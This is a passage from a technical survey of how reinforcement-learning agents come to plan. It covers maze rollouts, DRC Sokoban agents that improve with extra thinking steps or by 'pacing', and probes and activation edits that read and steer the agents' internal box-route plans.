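
Log-loss trains the agent's world model, a small network that predicts the next position and the goal's location from the hidden state and the chosen action. The training target for the goal is its true location, which the agent cannot see, so this prediction resembles the belief modules that Humplik and colleagues trained on task labels. Reward trains the policy, including when it runs a rollout and how the result affects its later choices. The designers supplied the rollout procedure, and no gradient passes through it, so training never directly encourages informative rollouts.

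The division is incomplete because gradients from both objectives shape the shared recurrent layer. It also has a third part, a value estimate trained on subsequent rewards. The world model produces the bit that marks a rollout as a success or failure, and the value estimate is not used in that scoring.

The imagined goal stays fixed during a rollout, so a rollout, like any planning from a fixed belief, does not count the benefit of ruling out squares as goal locations along the way. Any skill the agent has at exploring must therefore come from the stored policy.

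### When rollouts happen and what they gain

Jensen and colleagues trained five agents on 8 million episodes each, which covered only about 3% of the possible mazes. The trained agents found the goal and returned to it in close to the fewest possible moves. Rollouts made up about 30% of their decisions and took up roughly a ninth of the time in an episode. The agents ran more rollouts when far from the goal and at the start of a journey, and sometimes ran several in a row.

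To measure the benefit of rollouts, Jensen and colleagues made the agents run a set number of them just after first finding the goal, then prevented any more. The more rollouts the agents ran, up to at least 15, the fewer moves they needed to return to the goal. The extra updates helped much less when the network received no feedback from the rollouts, so the gain came mainly from the rollouts' content.

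The agents had learned when to use rollouts. They collected fewer rewards per episode when the researchers banned rollouts, and also when the researchers kept the number of rollouts the same but shuffled their timing.

Jensen and colleagues also isolated the effect of a single rollout. They drew rollouts from the same maze, position and hidden state until they had one that reached the goal and one that did not. The successful rollout made the agent more likely to take the first imagined move, and the failed one made it less likely. The policy therefore responds to whether a plan reaches the goal as well as to the moves it contains.

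This meets Bush and colleagues' standard for planning. Whether it counts as search is less clear. The agent would be searching if it remembered its earlier rollouts and compared them, but Jensen and colleagues think it more likely that each rollout nudges the hidden state toward a better policy, from which the next rollout is drawn. They liken this to a policy-gradient step on the activations instead of the weights:

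Δh ∝ (R − b) ∇ₕ log P(τ)

Here R is the reward of the imagined path τ, b is now a baseline, and P(τ) is the probability of the path under the current policy. A path that does better than the baseline becomes more likely, and a worse one becomes less likely. The study did not directly test whether the agent can remember several rollouts at once.

The experiment shows that reward can teach a network when to use a planning procedure and how to use its results. The designers built the procedure in, so the experiment doesn't show that reward would lead a network to develop one. The Sokoban agent, by contrast, has no rollout procedure.

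### Comparisons with people and rats

Jensen and colleagues also had 94 people play the maze game. People paused for longer in situations where the agents were more likely to run a rollout, but the correlation was weak, at 0.19. The distance to the goal predicted people's pauses better, at 0.27. After the researchers removed the effect of distance, the correlation with the agents' rollouts fell to 0.07, still above chance.

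The rollouts were compared with recordings from three rats in a similar maze. While a rat pauses, cells in its hippocampus sometimes fire in a sequence that traces a path through the maze, known as replay. When a replayed path reached the goal without crossing a wall, its first step matched the rat's next move 62% of the time, compared with 40% for other replays. The recordings cannot show whether the replay changed the rat's choice or the rat already intended to go that way, but the matched rollouts settle this question for the agent.

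### Why the agent needs rollouts at all

A rollout gives the agent no new information about the maze, so in principle look-ahead stored in the weights could replace it. Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that rollouts make up for what the weights have not stored. Networks with fewer units often ran more rollouts than larger ones at the same level of performance. Networks of every size also ran more rollouts early in training and increasingly acted without them as they gained experience.

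## A Sokoban agent that improves with extra thinking steps

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls, floor squares, boxes and targets. The player moves one square at a time, pushes boxes by walking into them, and wins by getting every box onto a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there.

Sokoban on boards of unlimited size is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle. No known method solves every level quickly as the boards grow. The boards here have only 64 squares, on which four boxes and a player have at most 38 million arrangements. When Taufeeque and colleagues used A*, a standard search algorithm, to find the shortest solutions, it took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level. A neural network has to choose each move with far less computation.

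### Levels and rewards

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, released Boxoban, a large collection of generated levels. Each has four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 grid whose outer ring is always wall. The 900,000 "unfiltered" training levels come straight from the generator. The medium levels are ones that a small network failed ten times in a row with its memory wiped at every step. The medium set therefore favours agents that carry computation forward from one move to the next. The hard set contains 3,332 levels that a larger network with a working memory also failed ten times.

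The agent loses 0.1 for every step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off one, and gains 10 for completing the level. Guez and colleagues' paper gives the step cost as 0.01, but Taufeeque and colleagues, who followed their set-up closely, use 0.1. The median solution of an unfiltered training level takes 30 moves, so it earns 4 for the boxes and 10 for completing the level, minus 3 for the steps, or 11 before discounting.

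A Sokoban agent sees the whole board, so the current image contains everything it needs to choose its best move, apart from the number of steps left before the time limit. Memory can therefore help the agent only by storing the results of computation, whereas in a bandit a recurrent network's memory accumulates evidence. This lets researchers study planning separately from inference about a hidden task.

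### The DRC(3,3) network

Guez and colleagues' agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The version called DRC(3,3) has three recurrent layers and runs three internal updates, called ticks, for each move. In Taufeeque and colleagues' copy, a move proceeds as follows:

1. An encoder of two convolutional layers turns the image, which has one pixel per square, into 32 numbers for each square.
2. Three ConvLSTM layers process the result in turn. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is laid out like the board. Each layer stores 64 numbers per square and updates each square from the 3×3 patch around it, using the same weights everywhere.
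3. The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer, and the three layers run again with the same weights. After three ticks, the network has done nine layers of sequential computation.
4. A layer of 256 units reads the whole board and feeds two outputs, or heads. The policy head gives the probabilities of the four moves, and the value head estimates future reward.

The memory persists between moves, so each move starts from the computation that the previous one left behind.

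Each recurrent layer spreads information by one square, so a signal can travel about nine squares per move by this route. A box's path around several walls can be longer than that. The network also has a shortcut called pool-and-inject, which takes the mean and maximum of each channel (one of the 32 numbers) over the whole board after each tick, combines them with learned weights, and gives the result to every square at the next tick. The result can indicate that a feature is present on the board, but not where. Guez and colleagues found that networks without the shortcut learned more slowly at first but eventually performed equally well.

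The network has 1.29 million parameters. Guez and colleagues' paper lists 2.04 million, but they confirmed to Taufeeque and colleagues that the two networks are comparable in size and that some of the printed figures are typographical errors. Judging by the difference between DRC(3,3) and the one-layer DRC(1,1), each recurrent layer has about 149,000 parameters, so the three have about 446,000. Most of the rest are in the 256-unit layer that reads the board.

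Both groups trained their agents with IMPALA, the actor-critic algorithm that Mikulik and colleagues used for their bandit agents. It is model-free, so no part of the loss trains the network to predict the next board. Taufeeque and colleagues trained for 2 billion steps with a discount of 0.97. Gradients run back through 20 moves, so training can strengthen computation that helps several moves later.

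### The behavioural case for planning

Guez and colleagues judged whether an agent plans by its behaviour rather than its internal workings. They expected a planner to generalise to new layouts, learn from little data and benefit from extra thinking time.

They compared DRC(3,3) with several other networks on unfiltered test levels. Three of the others had planning built into their structure:

| Network | Built-in planning structure | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
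|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep feedforward) | None | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates futures with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without a spatial layout | None | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Layers arranged as a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Layers that imitate dynamic programming | 12% | 56% |

The comparison somewhat favours DRC, because Guez and colleagues tuned its settings on Sokoban. I2A solved 90% of levels in its original paper, under different training conditions. The ResNet's 96% also complicates the planning interpretation, since a ResNet has no memory and works out each move from scratch. The gap between DRC and the ResNet is wider on medium levels, where DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% and the ResNet 59.4% at the end of Taufeeque and colleagues' training runs.

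To test learning from little data, Guez and colleagues trained agents on only 10,000 levels. DRC(3,3)'s solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels, while DRC(1,1)'s was 33.5 points lower. They also trained agents on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with up to seven. With seven boxes, the solve rate fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and 18.5% for DRC(1,1). I2A's solve rate had fallen by 34% in a similar test.

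Part of this generalisation must come from the architecture, because the rules for pushing a box are the same on every square and a convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere. But DRC(1,1) is also convolutional and generalised much less well, so the additional layers and ticks matter too. Bush and colleagues, who trained their own DRC(3,3) agent, point out that complex learned heuristics could produce the same behaviour without planning.

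Explicit search still did better on the hardest levels when it had enough time. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of the hard set in 10 hours, while a larger DRC with nine layers and one tick solved 80% in less than 48 minutes of evaluation.

### What six thinking steps change

During a thinking step, the agent sees the same board again and the environment ignores its chosen move. DRC(3,3) therefore gets three more ticks of computation but no new information. Thinking steps test planning better than generalisation does, since only the amount of computation changes. A ResNet cannot benefit, because the same image always gives it the same output.

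Guez and colleagues tested five trained DRC networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, forcing up to ten thinking steps at the start of each episode. Performance improved by about 5%. An LSTM without a spatial layout did not improve.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps raised the share of medium levels solved by 4.7 percentage points, to about 81%. The network solved 6.87% of levels only with the extra steps and 2.23% only without them. Performance dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) attribute the 4.7% figure to Guez and colleagues and to ten repeats of the first observation. Guez and colleagues' paper gives only an approximate figure, for up to ten steps, while 4.7% matches the 2024 result for six steps.

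Those two figures show a larger effect than the net gain suggests. With six thinking steps, the network solved nearly 30% of the levels it would otherwise have failed, and failed about 3% of those it would have solved. Any disturbance to the network would turn some failures into successes and some successes into failures, but it would not be expected to produce three new successes for every new failure. The return did not change in half of all levels. This would be very unlikely if the thinking steps carried the usual penalty, so the comparison evidently leaves that penalty out.

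The levels that the agent solves only with thinking steps tend to be ones where it would otherwise act too soon. Without thinking steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early in these levels, and much earlier than it did on average. In one level, it first pushed a box one square to the right, then blocked a third box's route while trying to put a second on its target. With six thinking steps, it placed the second box first and solved the level. Taufeeque and colleagues selected these levels because the agent failed them without thinking steps, so some difference in behaviour was inevitable, but the selection does not explain why the mistake was so often acting too soon. Thinking steps also helped more on levels with longer optimal solutions.

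Thinking time can also hurt the agent's performance. In another level, it took a longer route after six thinking steps than without any. Taufeeque and colleagues also tested larger levels made for human players, after replacing the network's output layers so that it could handle other board sizes. In most collections, two to four thinking steps helped a little and further steps did not, but one level took 128 steps to solve. The decline at high step counts may occur because the network lacks experience with long runs of identical images.

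Taufeeque and colleagues measured the benefit of extra thinking as the difference in solve rate between eight thinking steps and none. Most of the benefit emerged within the first 70 million of the 2 billion training steps. It grew a little until about 200 million steps, then stayed constant on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. They speculate that the network had learned by itself when to take more time on medium levels, so forced thinking steps added less.

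DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick per move, also benefits from thinking steps. The effect therefore does not require several ticks per move, and memory that persists between moves may be enough.

### Pacing

The standard agent has no action for waiting. Instead, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and argue that training encourages it because it gives the network time to improve its plan before an irreversible push.

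Each step carries a penalty of 0.1, and discounting removes 3% of the agent's future reward. At the start of a 30-move level, that future reward is worth roughly 4, so a wasted step lowers the return by about 0.2. On a rough calculation, wasting six steps on every medium level would make up for the lost reward only if it raised the solve rate by around 20 percentage points, and the measured gain is less than five. Pacing can therefore increase the return only if the agent does it selectively, on levels where its plan is poor.

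The agent does seem to pace selectively. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 cycles on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps. They used a linear probe to read the agent's planned box movements from its activations and compared the plan with what the agent later did. On hard levels, the plan's F1 score, an accuracy measure that balances missed moves against false ones, was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same time step in episodes without a cycle. During cycles, the score rose by 0.96 points per step and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 0.60 points and 1.37 squares outside them.

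The faster improvement does not show that pacing causes it. Taufeeque and colleagues matched the two groups by time step but not by plan quality, and a poor plan has more room to improve. Their other experiments are better evidence, because they changed the time available and observed what happened to the cycles:

- Six forced thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the cycles that would have occurred in the first five steps.
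- When the agent was about to start a cycle, they made it take the same number of thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original path for 30 steps or more.
- They trained new networks that had a waiting action, with a penalty between 0.05 and 0.1 per step, against 0.1 for a move. When waiting was cheaper, the networks waited more, and the total number of steps spent in cycles, including waits, stayed roughly constant.

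The replacement experiment shows that standing still would serve the agent as well as most of its cycles do. The training experiment shows that agents replace much of their walking with waiting when waiting is penalized slightly less than moving. This result is less clear-cut than the others because the solve rate fell from 70% to 60% across these networks. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the performance as similar, but the drop is twice the gain from six thinking steps.

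They also describe most cycles as deliberate, but the evidence for that is weaker. A probe for detecting from the activations whether the agent was in a cycle scored 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes, and they conclude that the network probably does not represent this. The same experiments also fit a simpler explanation, in which the agent wanders when its plan is weak because no push has much support, and stops when the plan improves. Training would preserve this habit because wandering loses less reward than a push that makes the puzzle unsolvable.

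Some cycles are not caused by a lack of thinking time. In a hand-made level with two equally good routes, the agent took three steps to the right, then turned back and went left. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that a small fraction of cycles are accidental.

### Other agents given more computation per action

*HRM-Agent* (Dang and Rawlinson, 2025) also trains a recurrent network with rewards. It adapts the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has a fast and a slow recurrent module and which its designers had trained on puzzles with known answers. Dang and Rawlinson used Q-learning, with no supervised targets, to train a version with about 540,000 parameters to reach a goal in small, fully visible mazes whose doors opened and closed at random. The trained agents reached the goal in about 99% of episodes, by paths close to the shortest possible.

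Dang and Rawlinson compared agents that kept their recurrent state from one move to the next with agents that started each move from a random state. In the mazes with randomly placed walls, four of the five agents that kept their state learned faster. The kept state was closer than a random one to the state the agent settled on for the next move, and it changed more when a door had changed. Dang and Rawlinson take this as a sign that the state contains a plan. But the kept state was almost guaranteed to be closer than a random one, and the larger change might show only that a different image produces a different state. They did not read a plan from the activations or edit one.

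HRM-Agent does not replicate the thinking-step result either. The original HRM can vary how long it computes, but Dang and Rawlinson switched this feature off, so every move received the same amount of computation. Their training also passes no gradients between moves, while DRC's gradients span 20 moves.

In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) treat a policy as a program with a limited running time. They prove that, for suitable time limits, there are tasks on which every faster policy does arbitrarily worse than the best slower one. Their proof uses a one-move task in which the state contains a program's code and the correct action is the opposite of what that program would choose. A fast program therefore fails when the state contains its own code, while a slower one has time to simulate the program and choose the opposite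 action. The theorem does not show that four-box Sokoban is such a task.

They suggest that limited computation can act like partial observability. An agent that sees everything but cannot work out the consequences within one move can benefit from memory, just as an agent that lacks information can. This would explain why memory helps a recurrent agent in Sokoban.

The experiments used a network that applies one gated block several times per move, so the amount of computation could change without adding parameters. The 31 test tasks included a grid game in which the agent carries boxes to targets. In one version with four boxes, the network with ten recurrent steps solved 99.6% of its training tasks, while a feedforward network of similar size solved 34%. A ResNet with about five times as many parameters almost matched the recurrent network, at 98.8%. In Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing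 a switch also flips its neighbours, the recurrent network finished training at 72% on a 4×5 board, while the other two networks finished below 2%.

Extra computation could have helped by producing better training data or by making better use of the same data. To separate these effects, Ghugare and colleagues trained a second agent on the experience of a first. The largest improvement came when the second agent used five recurrent steps and the first used only one. The weaker agent's data were nearly sufficient to train the stronger one, so most of the benefit came from what the stronger network could compute.

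Ghugare and colleagues trained a separate network for each number of recurrent steps, whereas the thinking steps in the Sokoban result give an already trained network more computation than it was trained to use on a board.

Ghugare and colleagues also estimated how much return an agent with five recurrent steps would lose if it temporarily used only one. In the box-carrying game, the loss peaked in the first half of the episode and fell towards zero as the boxes reached their places. The Sokoban agent's cycles are also concentrated at the start of a level. Their networks use the same number of recurrent steps in every state, so they cannot take more steps when the extra steps would help most.

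## Reading and changing the Sokoban agent's plan

Thinking steps help the Sokoban agent solve levels, but the higher solve rate does not show what the network computes during them. Bush and colleagues looked inside their own DRC(3,3) agent, which has 32 channels per layer and trained for 250 million steps, an eighth as many as the agent of Taufeeque and colleagues. Its input is seven numbers for each of the 64 inner squares, not an image. Because the network's memory is laid out like the board, Bush and colleagues expected each position in memory to hold the part of any plan that concerns its square.

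### Two labels for every square

They tested this with two concepts, each of which gives every square one of five labels:

- Agent approach direction: the direction from which the agent will next enter the square (up, down, left or right), or "never" if it will not enter the square again.
- Box push direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if no box will leave it again.

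Suppose the agent is about to push a box two squares right and then one square up onto a target. The box's square and the next one are labeled "right", and the one after that is labeled "up". Once the box has moved, the label on its old square changes to "never", unless another box will cross it later. Across the whole board, the labels map the routes that the boxes and the agent will take.

These labels describe what the agent goes on to do, including its mistakes, so Bush and colleagues ran each episode to its end before labelling every square at every step. A probe that predicts the labels therefore decodes a forecast of the agent's behaviour, which may differ from the correct solution.

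### A probe with 160 weights

Each probe reads one layer's cell state (the longer-lasting half of an LSTM's memory) at one square, after the last of the three ticks. It computes a weighted sum of these 32 numbers for each of the five labels and picks the label with the highest sum, so it has 160 weights. Because it doesn't read the cell state at neighbouring squares, it cannot trace a route or check whether a wall blocks one. If it gives the right direction, the network must already have stored that information at that position. The probe also cannot have memorised the answers, because it was trained on about 6.8 million labelled squares and tested on different levels. For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained larger probes, with 1,440 weights, on the 3×3 patch around each square.

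Accuracy would overstate how well these probes perform, because about four in five squares have the label "never" for the agent and nine in ten have it for boxes. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for the five labels. A probe that always predicted "never" would score below 0.2. The values below are averages of the per-label scores they report.

| Probe reads | Agent direction, one square | Agent direction, 3×3 patch | Box direction, one square | Box direction, 3×3 patch |
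|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Raw observation | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The probes in the bottom row read the board instead of the network. They show how well a probe can guess the labels from the layout alone. For example, no box leaves a wall square, and the agent cannot push a box down from the top row because it cannot stand above the box. A 3×3 patch contains more of this information than a single square, so the baseline score roughly doubles, but it stays far below the scores of the probes that read the network.

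The raw-board baseline does not rule out the reservoir effect seen in untrained bandit agents, because one position in a DRC's memory mixes information from many squares that a probe on the raw board does not have access to. An untrained DRC would have been a useful second baseline.

Reading a patch instead of a single square raises the network's scores by 1 to 8 points and the baseline's by 24 to 27. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores each square's label mainly at that square. They also probed for simpler concepts that omit direction and record only whether the agent will enter a square again or a box will leave it again. Scores rose only slightly, so the network represents directions as well as locations.

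The decoded labels usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, and the agent often has a complete plan very early in the episode. Mistakes are more common in the agent's own path than in the box routes, especially where it walks without pushing. Bush and colleagues think the agent mainly plans the box routes and then adds its own movements. In hand-made levels with no player on the board, the probes still decoded routes from boxes to targets, although the plan later disappeared in some of them.

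### The plan over 15 extra ticks

Bush and colleagues tested what happens during thinking steps by holding the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes and applying the probes after each of the 15 ticks. Macro F1 rose over these ticks for both concepts in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their network's plans also grew longer and more accurate during thinking steps. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

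A rising score means that the plan better matches what the agent later does. The plan may have improved, but the score would also rise if the agent had only settled on one of two equally good routes.

Results on a set of hand-made levels link the extra ticks to better play. Each level has a box beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor, making the level unsolvable. With corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps respectively to solve at least half of the levels. It therefore needed about one more step, or three ticks, for every four additional squares. In the longest corridors, Bush and colleagues saw the agent first plan to push the box onto the nearby target, then switch to pushing it aside once its planned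 path through the corridor extended to the entrance.

### Steering the agent by editing its plan

A probe's weights for a label can also be used to write that label into the network. For example, adding the 32 weights for "left" to the cell state at a square makes the probe more likely to predict "left" there. If the agent uses the plan, its behaviour should change to match.

Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 25 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Rotations and reflections turned each set into 200 levels. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. Bush and colleagues added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector to the square at the start of the long route until the agent had entered that square or pushed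 the box off it. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The control used random vectors of similar size. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five probes.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box route, trained probe | Box route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
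| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors did surprisingly well. On the agent's path, their success rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 points, so in each layer at least one of the five random probes must have worked on most levels. Apparently, adding almost any large vector to the squares of the short path can make the agent avoid it. The clearest result is for boxes in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked, and the weakest is for boxes in layer 1.

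The box probes also show that a higher probe score does not guarantee more successful edits. The single-square probes for box direction scored 0.87 in both layers 1 and 3, but editing layer 1 succeeded in 56% of levels and editing layer 3 in 81%. Layer 2 had the highest score, but its success rate was between the other two.

When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors and added only the direction, success fell much more for the agent's path than for the box route. They suggest that the network plans the agent's path largely by avoiding certain squares.

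Edits can also improve play. Bush and colleagues made 200 more corridor levels, which the agent never solved without thinking steps and mostly solved with them. They then replaced the thinking steps with an edit. One version added a vector at the corridor entrance to indicate that the agent would walk through it. Another added a vector at the nearby box to indicate that the agent would push it aside. Both made the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed, but in different layers. In layer 2, the path vector was highly successful, while the box vector did no better than a random one. In layer 3, the box vector did much better than the path vector. Disturbance alone is a less likely explanation here, because the agent had to solve levels that it always failed without thinking steps or an edit.

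### The same probes on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on the hard Boxoban levels. Their probes read the full LSTM state from all three layers, which is 192 numbers per square. They skipped the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. They then edited the activations and measured the causal effect, the percentage of cases in which the agent's action changed as intended.

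| Probe | F1 | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

Their edit is more precise than adding a fixed vector. For a probe with weights p, activations h and a chosen strength α, it is

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

This is the smallest change that raises the score of the desired label to α, and it does nothing if the score is already that high. They also set the scores of the other four labels to zero.

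Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the box edit tended to fail when the new direction would leave a box stuck, for example against a wall that it later had to come away from. They therefore also report a best case, trying all three alternative directions and counting a success if any of them works without trapping the box. Three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would produce at least one success 87% of the time, so the rise to 82.5% is no evidence that trapped boxes explain the failures. For the agent probe, three independent attempts at 7.1% would give 20%, almost exactly the reported best case.

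### Why the two sets of numbers differ

Differences between the levels explain part of the gap. Bush and colleagues' levels have two routes that both lead to a solution, and the other boxes need little work. On a hard level, many of the directions an experimenter might impose would not help or would prevent a solution, and they conflict with the rest of the network's plan.

The edits also covered different amounts of the board. Bush and colleagues marked every square of the short way as "never" at every step, so the edited plan was consistent over a whole region. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square where the box or agent currently stood. This could hold the agent to one of two equally good plans, but when they imposed a worse plan and then stopped editing, the agent usually formed and followed a better one. They suspect the other squares still held information that contradicted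 the edit.

This probably matters most for the agent's own path, where the two studies' success rates differ most, at 90–99% in one and 7% in the other. Bush and colleagues' path edits depended heavily on the "never" vectors, which have no equivalent in the single-square edit. The studies also label paths differently. Bush and colleagues label a square by the direction from which the agent enters it, while Taufeeque and colleagues use the direction in which the agent leaves.

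The two studies' success rates also measure different things. One is how often the agent completes a level by a particular route, and the other is how often its action changes as intended.

### When a probe predicts but does not steer

The agent-direction probe on hard levels predicts fairly well and steers badly. There are several possible reasons:

- The network may derive the agent's path from the box plan. To push a box to the right, the agent has to reach its left side, so a network that has the next push can work out the walk. If it recalculates the walk at every tick, an edit to the walk will soon disappear.
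- The network may store the same information in several places, so that an edit to one of them loses to the others.
- The probe may have found a pattern that accompanies the information that later computations read, without being part of it.

A failed edit therefore shows only that changing this pattern at this square does not control the next move. The network may still use the agent's path. In the corridor levels, adding a vector for the agent's path changed where the agent pushed a box, which suggests that the path influences box routes, in addition to box routes influencing walking.

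The box directions predict the agent's behaviour far ahead, and editing them changes that behaviour even on levels not designed for the purpose. This meets both conditions for a causally represented plan, at least for the boxes. The edits do not show how the network arrives at a route or whether it compares routes before choosing one.

### When plans appear in training

Bush and colleagues saved their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training and fitted new probes to each version, since the labels change with the agent's behaviour. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each version failed by default but solved after five thinking steps. This count was strongly correlated with how well the probes could read the agent's plans. The agent began to benefit reliably from thinking steps only once the probes could read its plans well. The benefit was also associated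 with how much the plan improved between the first and fifteenth ticks.

These correlations come from a single training run, in which most skills improved together. Early in training, the agent also moves erratically, so its future moves would be hard to predict from any activations. The count leaves out levels that the agent solved by default but failed after thinking, so it overstates the net benefit. The interventions are better evidence that the plans affect the agent's behaviour.

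### Larger boards without the output layers

The original network cannot play on a larger board because its 256-unit layer only accepts input from a 10×10 board, but its convolutional layers have no such limit. Taufeeque and colleagues removed the 256-unit layer and used probes on the third recurrent layer to predict the next action at every square. They combined each action's predictions over the board using the mean, the maximum and the share of squares where the probes favoured it, and fitted the few weights needed on 3,000 levels. The new output reached 83% accuracy on those levels and 77.9% on medium validation levels.

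They then tested it on levels made for human players, with a limit of 1,000 steps:

| Level size | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10×10 | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels. The recurrent layers therefore contain most of what the agent needs to choose its moves, and their computation works to some extent on boards it was not trained on. The share of levels solved falls steeply as the levels get larger, though larger human-made levels are also likely to be harder.

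In a simpler test, on n×n boards with one long zig-zag path, the agent solved every level up to n = 15 and failed from n = 16 upwards. Extra thinking steps never helped, so lack of time cannot explain the failure.

### Other networks and another game

Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a DRC with nine layers and one tick, and in one with a single layer and nine ticks. Like DRC(3,3), both run nine recurrent layers per move. An agent can thus learn to plan without repeating its computation within a move, although it still carries its memory from one move to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues' main findings held even for DRC(1,1).

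Both groups also report plans in ResNets trained on Sokoban, which have no memory. In theirs, Taufeeque and colleagues could confirm only that the plan is causally represented. An agent can therefore represent a plan without recurrence, but it needs memory to improve the plan from one step to the next.

There is little evidence from outside Sokoban. Bush and colleagues also probed a DRC trained on Mini PacMan, a small maze game in which the player collects food and avoids ghosts, but they describe the results as preliminary. Sokoban suits this method unusually well because future moves can be drawn as arrows on a fixed grid, and a convolutional memory has a place for each arrow. Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

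### A repeat by AI agents

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether AI agents could rediscover Bush and colleagues' findings. Their system, Station, runs six language-model agents that choose their own experiments and read each other's papers. The agents received the Sokoban environment, a trained agent and the question of whether model-free agents form internal plans. They could not access the web or the original results. Du and Chung divided the findings into 11 parts and ran Station three times. On average, the agents recovered 8.33 of the 11 in their final reports. They recovered 99% of the findings on probing, 64% of those on how plans develop and 61% of those on interventions. Other AI research systems recovered 6% to 19% of the total.

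Station's result is at best a partly independent rediscovery. Stephen Chung co-wrote both papers, and the scoring measured agreement with Bush and colleagues' findings. Some of the language models have knowledge cutoffs after the original paper's publication in April 2025, and Du and Chung cannot rule out that they had seen its results. They point out that the weaker systems could have seen them too, and that a finding counted only if the report backed it with experiments. Station was given an already trained agent along with the task, so its success suggests that the analysis can be repeated, but not that reward training reliably produces planners. Taufeeque and colleagues' results are stronger evidence on that question because they trained a separate network, although they adapted some of Bush and colleagues' probe design and the two papers share an author.

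## How the Sokoban network builds its plan

Probes and edits showed that the Sokoban agent stores its future box pushes square by square and acts on them, but they did not show how a route gets into memory. In a 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues answered much of this question by examining the weights of the DRC(3,3) network from their 2024 work. The network had learned from reward alone, and they have since released it with their other networks as *Trained learned planners*.

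### What a kernel connects

Each of the three layers has a hidden state of 32 channels. A channel holds one number for every square, so the network carries 96 maps of the board. Four gates update each channel at every tick:

c = f ⊙ c_old + i ⊙ j

h = o ⊙ tanh(c)

Here h is the hidden state, c is the cell state, and ⊙ multiplies two maps square by square. To compute a gate, the network applies small kernels (grids of weights) to the encoder's output, the hidden state of the layer below and the layer's own hidden state from the previous tick. It then adds the results and squashes the sum to between 0 and 1 for the gates j and f, or between −1 and 1 for i and o. A 3×3 kernel from channel A to channel B determines how A's activity in a 3×3 block of squares changes B at the centre of the block.

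To test which parts of the network matter, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced each with its average value. Replacing the forget gate f lowered performance by 2.7%, and replacing the cell state c at the first tick of every step lowered it by 21%. Replacing i, j, o or h left the agent unable to solve any level. They therefore followed the plan through the hidden state h and mostly ignored c and f. The 21% drop is a sizeable effect to ignore, but most levels evidently do not depend on the cell state at that tick.

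The encoder is easier to interpret because it contains no nonlinearity. Its two convolutions and the kernel that follows therefore combine into one 9×9 kernel from the image to each gate. That kernel shows which objects, up to four squares away, activate a channel.

### Path channels

A path channel is a channel of the hidden state whose activation at a square marks a future move from that square. If the box-right channel is active at a square, the agent will push a box right when one stands there. Taufeeque and colleagues sorted all 96 channels by inspection:

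| Group | Channels | What an active square means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box off it in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave it in one particular direction |
| Combined plan | 29 | Planned moves in several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | A target, sometimes also a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Nothing identifiable |

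The first three groups are the 59 path channels. Many channels hold a map offset by one or two squares from the real board, and the researchers shifted these maps back before interpreting them. This offset may partly explain why probes that read a 3×3 patch did slightly better than probes that read one square.

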